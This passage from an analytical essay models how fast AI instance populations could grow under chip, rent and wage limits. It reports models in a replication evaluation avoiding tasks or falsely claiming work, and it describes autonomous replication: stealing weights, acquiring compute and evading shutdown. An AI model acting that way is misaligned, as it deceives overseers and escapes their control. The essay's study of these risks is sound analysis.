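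Epoch AI illustrates how long such gains could last with a scenario in which the two largest developers start with 20 per cent of the world's computing power and quadruple their own each year, while the world's total triples. Their share grows by a third each year, so it doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80 per cent within five. The table shows the same growth rate applied to other starting shares.

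| Starting share | Largest possible increase | Years of 2.5-fold hardware growth that would have the same effect | Years until the share reaches 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 10,000-fold | 10 | 32 |
| 1% | 100-fold | 5 | 16 |
| 11% (OpenAI) | 9-fold | 2.4 | 7.7 |
| 38% (all five developers) | 2.6-fold | 1 | 3.3 |

A small population can outgrow the chip stock for decades, but the largest can't for long. Once the developers in Epoch AI's example have displaced all other users, they can grow only threefold a year, and r falls from 1.39 to 1.10. Continuing to grow fourfold would then require the world to more than double its spending on AI hardware every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically.

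### Paying the rent out of income

Most developers that want more hardware have to rent it, including OpenAI and Anthropic, which own hardly any. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI.

Suppose that an instance brings in an income w per month, that the hardware for it costs p per month, and that the landlord wants payment in advance. If all the income goes into rent for the next period, each instance pays for w/p instances. With payment periods of length T, the growth rate is

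r = ln(w/p)/T

The population's growth depends as much on how quickly money comes back as on the profit margin. With w/p = 1.2 and monthly payment, the population grows by 20 per cent a month, or about ninefold a year. This is far faster than the hardware stock grows, although the margin is modest. With weekly payment, the same margin would pay for 13,000-fold growth in a year. If customers paid a month late, each dollar would take two months to come back, and the population would only triple in a year.

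The formula is also very sensitive to the rent. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that price for actual H100 rentals in mid-October, while the median advertised price was $3.53. If an instance occupies one H100 and earns $3.30 an hour, w/p is 1.2 at the transaction price and the population grows ninefold a year. At the advertised price, w/p is 0.93 and the population shrinks by more than half.

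Companies don't spend all their income on rent. If the owners in the example keep a tenth of it for salaries or profit, growth falls from ninefold to 2.5-fold. But investors can supply money that the instances haven't earned yet. Anthropic's yearly revenue rate rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. If it grew at a steady rate, the company took in about $4.4 billion that quarter. It reportedly spent about $3 billion on computing in the same quarter and $6 billion in the next. First-quarter revenue was therefore 1.45 times spending on computing, which would pay for growth of 45 per cent a quarter, or a little over fourfold a year. Spending doubled, so the company must have used money from investors, the higher revenue of the second quarter, or both.

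Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), a case study of Anthropic, concludes that financing is unlikely to be the first thing that stops frontier developers' computing power from growing. If that is right, an AI population that rents hardware could expand faster than its income alone would allow, and the number of chips for rent may matter more than its income.

### Buying the hardware

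A buyer pays for years of use at once, so the same income buys much slower growth. If m is the yearly net income per instance and H is the price of the hardware for one instance, then

r = m/H

Amazon's data centre in New Carlisle cost $50,000 per H100-equivalent, including the building. An instance that earns $3.30 an hour makes about $28,900 a year if it runs continuously. Even before electricity and repairs are paid for, r is only 0.58, which means the population grows 1.8-fold a year.

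The same instance doing the same work supports ninefold growth by renting chips and 1.8-fold growth by buying them. Renting allows faster growth because someone else has already paid for the chips. A population can therefore expand this way only until it has taken over the hardware that others have built. After that, someone has to pay the full price of each additional chip and wait for it to arrive.

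The purchase price also rises with demand. The New Indian Express' *NVIDIA GPU price rise pushes up AI infrastructure costs* reports that Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000, a workstation chip, cost about $8,565 at its March 2025 release and $16,000 in 2026. If a buyer's net income per chip stayed the same, that increase would cut r by almost half.

### Rising rents

When a population tries to grow ninefold a year on hardware that grows 2.5-fold, its owners have to outbid other users. The rent climbs until the population can afford to grow only as fast as the hardware does, at

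w/p = e^(gT)

where g is the growth rate of the hardware. With g = 0.92 a year and monthly payment, w/p is 1.08. To get there from 1.2, the rent has to rise by only 11 per cent. A small change in price is therefore enough to remove the difference between ninefold and 2.5-fold growth, as long as growth depends on income. If investors keep adding money, the rent has to rise further before the bidding stops.

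Rents in 2026 rose by much more than 11 per cent. Epoch AI reported in May that the price of an hour on a GPU, the usual kind of AI chip, was up about 30 per cent, and named Anthropic and OpenAI as the most likely cause. Later in the year, Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cited figures from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Since January, rents had risen 160 per cent for the H200, 120 per cent for the B200 and 35 per cent for the H100. Even the A100, by then six years old, cost more to rent than it had in January.

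The H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as the H100 but has more high-bandwidth memory, so the large gap between their rents suggests that tenants were paying for memory. Agents with long contexts would create that demand. If they did, they were part of the AI population that was displacing other users, and the figures for arithmetic speed understate how much of the useful hardware that population was taking.

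More recently the market seems to have turned, and The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus. A lower rent raises w/p, so a population that pays its own rent can grow faster again, but only if there is enough paid work for the new instances. If rents are falling because that work has run out, w will soon fall too.

### Hanson's argument about wages

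The income per instance, w, also depends on the number of instances. Hanson worked this out in 1994 for an uploaded contract lawyer. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. She agrees if the copy could earn enough to make its life worth living, and the copy may borrow the price of its own brain and body and repay the loan from its wages. As long as lawyers earn more than that minimum, she has the same reason to agree to another copy. Each copy competes with the other lawyers, so the wage falls until another copy would no longer be worthwhile.

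Hanson's argument needs only a few uploads who think this way, as long as there are too many of them to agree to keep wages up. The others can refuse to copy themselves, but they still have to compete at the lower wage. Many lawyers would lose their jobs even as the total number of lawyers rose, and a large fraction of working lawyers would be copies of the one willing to work for the least. The process could stop early if no capable upload thought such a life worth living. Hanson doubted that it would, because the uploads most willing to accept low wages would make up more and more of the population.

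Hanson later put the result as a sum, in an interview with Gizmodo. The wage for a job falls to the cost of renting and running the hardware, plus each copy's share of the training cost, plus whatever extra it takes to get two productive emulations to compete for that kind of job. If F is the training cost, n the number of trained copies and x the extra payment, then

w = p + F/n + x

Suppose training costs $1 billion and a million copies each run for a year on one H100, which rents for $24,000 a year. Each copy's share of the training cost is then $1,000. If x is small, w/p is about 1.04, and the whole margin goes to repaying the training cost.

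Rising rents and falling wages both push w/p towards 1. If hardware is scarce, instances compete for chips, which raises p towards w. If chips are plentiful but paid work is scarce, instances compete for jobs, which lowers w towards p. Either way, the population cannot keep outgrowing its hardware by spending what it earns. Growth then slows to the rate at which factories can make hardware, as Hanson concluded.

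In the growth model in Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, machines at first do only the few jobs in which they have the greatest advantage, and human wages rise along with computer productivity. Only later in the model, when machines do most jobs, can substitution make wages fall as fast as the price of computers. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* gives another reason wages could fall. If the number of AI workers grows much faster than the number of factories, vehicles and tools, each additional worker has less equipment to work with and produces less.

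In a standard economic model where capital receives a third of all income, wages vary with the cube root of capital per worker. If w/p is 1.2, wages can fall by a sixth before an instance no longer covers its rent. Wages fall that far when total labour, including human labour, has grown by 73 per cent relative to capital, so AI has only a slight effect on wages while it does a small part of the world's work. In a narrow occupation such as contract law, where a few thousand additional workers could double the supply, wages would fall that far much sooner.

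The argument is also weaker when one company controls all the copies. Hanson expected some families of copies to decide centrally how many copies to make, to keep prices up. OpenAI and Anthropic can do this with their closed models because no instance can independently offer to work for less. The two companies still compete with each other and with models whose weights anyone can download and run for little more than the cost of renting hardware.

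### Hardware taken without permission

An AI system that acquired hardware against the wishes of the people responsible for it would escape some of these limits, at least at first. Researchers call this autonomous or rogue replication. The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench*, published in 2025, divides the ability into four parts: obtaining a model's weights, getting money or computing power, running a copy on new machines, and keeping it running.

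The institute tested seven leading models of the time and concluded that none could do everything required. For 15 of the 20 kinds of task, the best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. For the hardest versions, this was true of 9 of the 20. This is a generous measure, since a model that succeeds in only 7 per cent of its attempts would meet it. The models did well at renting computing power through cloud companies' ordinary services. They never passed an identity check, and they had trouble keeping copies running and getting past realistic protection for the weights.

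A model that fails a necessary step in these tests probably can't replicate, but one that passes each step separately may still fail to do them all in sequence. Some models also avoided tasks or claimed to have done work that they hadn't, so the scores may understate what they can do. The institute found a clear upward trend and expected scores on the identity check to improve substantially as image generation got better. The models it tested are now well out of date. In a 2026 assessment, METR found it plausible that AI agents working inside AI companies could start a minimal unauthorised deployment.

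Neither finding gives a growth rate. The formula for renting also applies to an unauthorised population that has to rent its hardware, with an added term for instances that are shut down. At w/p = 1.2 and monthly payment, losing one instance in six each month would cancel all growth. Without losses, a population that began on a single eight-chip server and grew ninefold a year would need almost five years to reach 1 per cent of the chips that existed in mid-2026.

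An AI population that takes hardware without paying for it is not limited by its income. But most AI chips are in large data centres owned by a handful of companies, and in a busy data centre every unauthorised instance takes capacity from a paying customer, which gives the owner a reason to look for the cause. Idle or poorly supervised machines would be easier to use unnoticed, but there are far fewer of them and they are less powerful. Even someone who takes the danger seriously can therefore doubt that such a population would ever hold several per cent of the world's chips, especially if governments and manufacturers track chips more closely as AI becomes more capable. A much smaller population could still do harm.

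### One company's cluster or most of the world's chips

People who estimate how many copies of the first human-level AI could run disagree about which hardware to count. Some count the cluster that trained the model, as in the 3D/T rule. Others think this describes only the first few months at most, and that the estimate should be based on how many copies would fit on nearly all the world's chips.

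The argument for the smaller base is that nobody could get hold of the rest quickly. Rival developers would be bidding for the same chips, and much of the hardware would be under contract to other users. Customers would need time to decide what to buy from the new system, so the money to rent more chips wouldn't arrive at once. A government that built such a system might refuse, for security reasons, to run it on machines it didn't control. If two or three projects succeeded at about the same time, the total would be two or three times as large, but still a small fraction of what the world's hardware could run.

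Supporters of the larger base reply that a company with AI workers could pay more for a chip than anyone else. If an instance on one H100 did work worth $100,000 a year and the chip's annual rent was $24,000, w/p would be a little over 4. The mid-2026 stock was about 110 times the size of Colossus 1. A company that started with a cluster as large as Colossus 1 could earn enough to rent the whole stock in three to four months, if rents stayed the same and it found enough work. Competition between developers wouldn't prevent this outcome, because if two companies with equally capable models bid for the same data centre, it runs human-level AI whichever of them wins. The weights could also leak, in which case people everywhere would start running them.

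The two sides also disagree about what a halt in AI progress would mean. Those who count only the training cluster think it might limit the number of copies for years if, for example, a government stopped further development or a war over Taiwan cut off the supply of chips. But during such a war, people could still load an existing model onto chips that had already been made. A government ban could prevent this if it covered the use of models as well as their training.

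Defining the population resolves part of the disagreement. An estimate for one company's model should start with the training cluster and the company's other hardware. In Epoch AI's figures, even the largest developer had only about a ninth of the hardware in operation. For an estimate of all AI systems of a given ability, the total hardware in operation becomes relevant once several companies have such systems, because chips that one company fails to get are likely to go to another.

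At the fourfold yearly growth of recent years, a company that started with a cluster the size of Colossus 1 would need about eleven years to take over the world stock, which itself grows 2.6-fold a year. At ninefold growth it would need about four years. Taking over within months requires the w/p of 4 in the example above and rents that hardly rise with the company's demand. But even if the company didn't have to outbid anyone, renting the whole mid-2026 stock at $2.74 an hour would cost about $790 billion a year, twenty times what Anthropic was spending on computing.

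Long contracts would slow a takeover less than they seem to, because a company that rents hardware can sublet it. OpenAI reportedly rents most of its hardware for years at a time, but those chips stay off the market only while OpenAI has a better use for them than subletting. xAI built Colossus 1 for its own models but rented it to a competitor when the offer was high enough.
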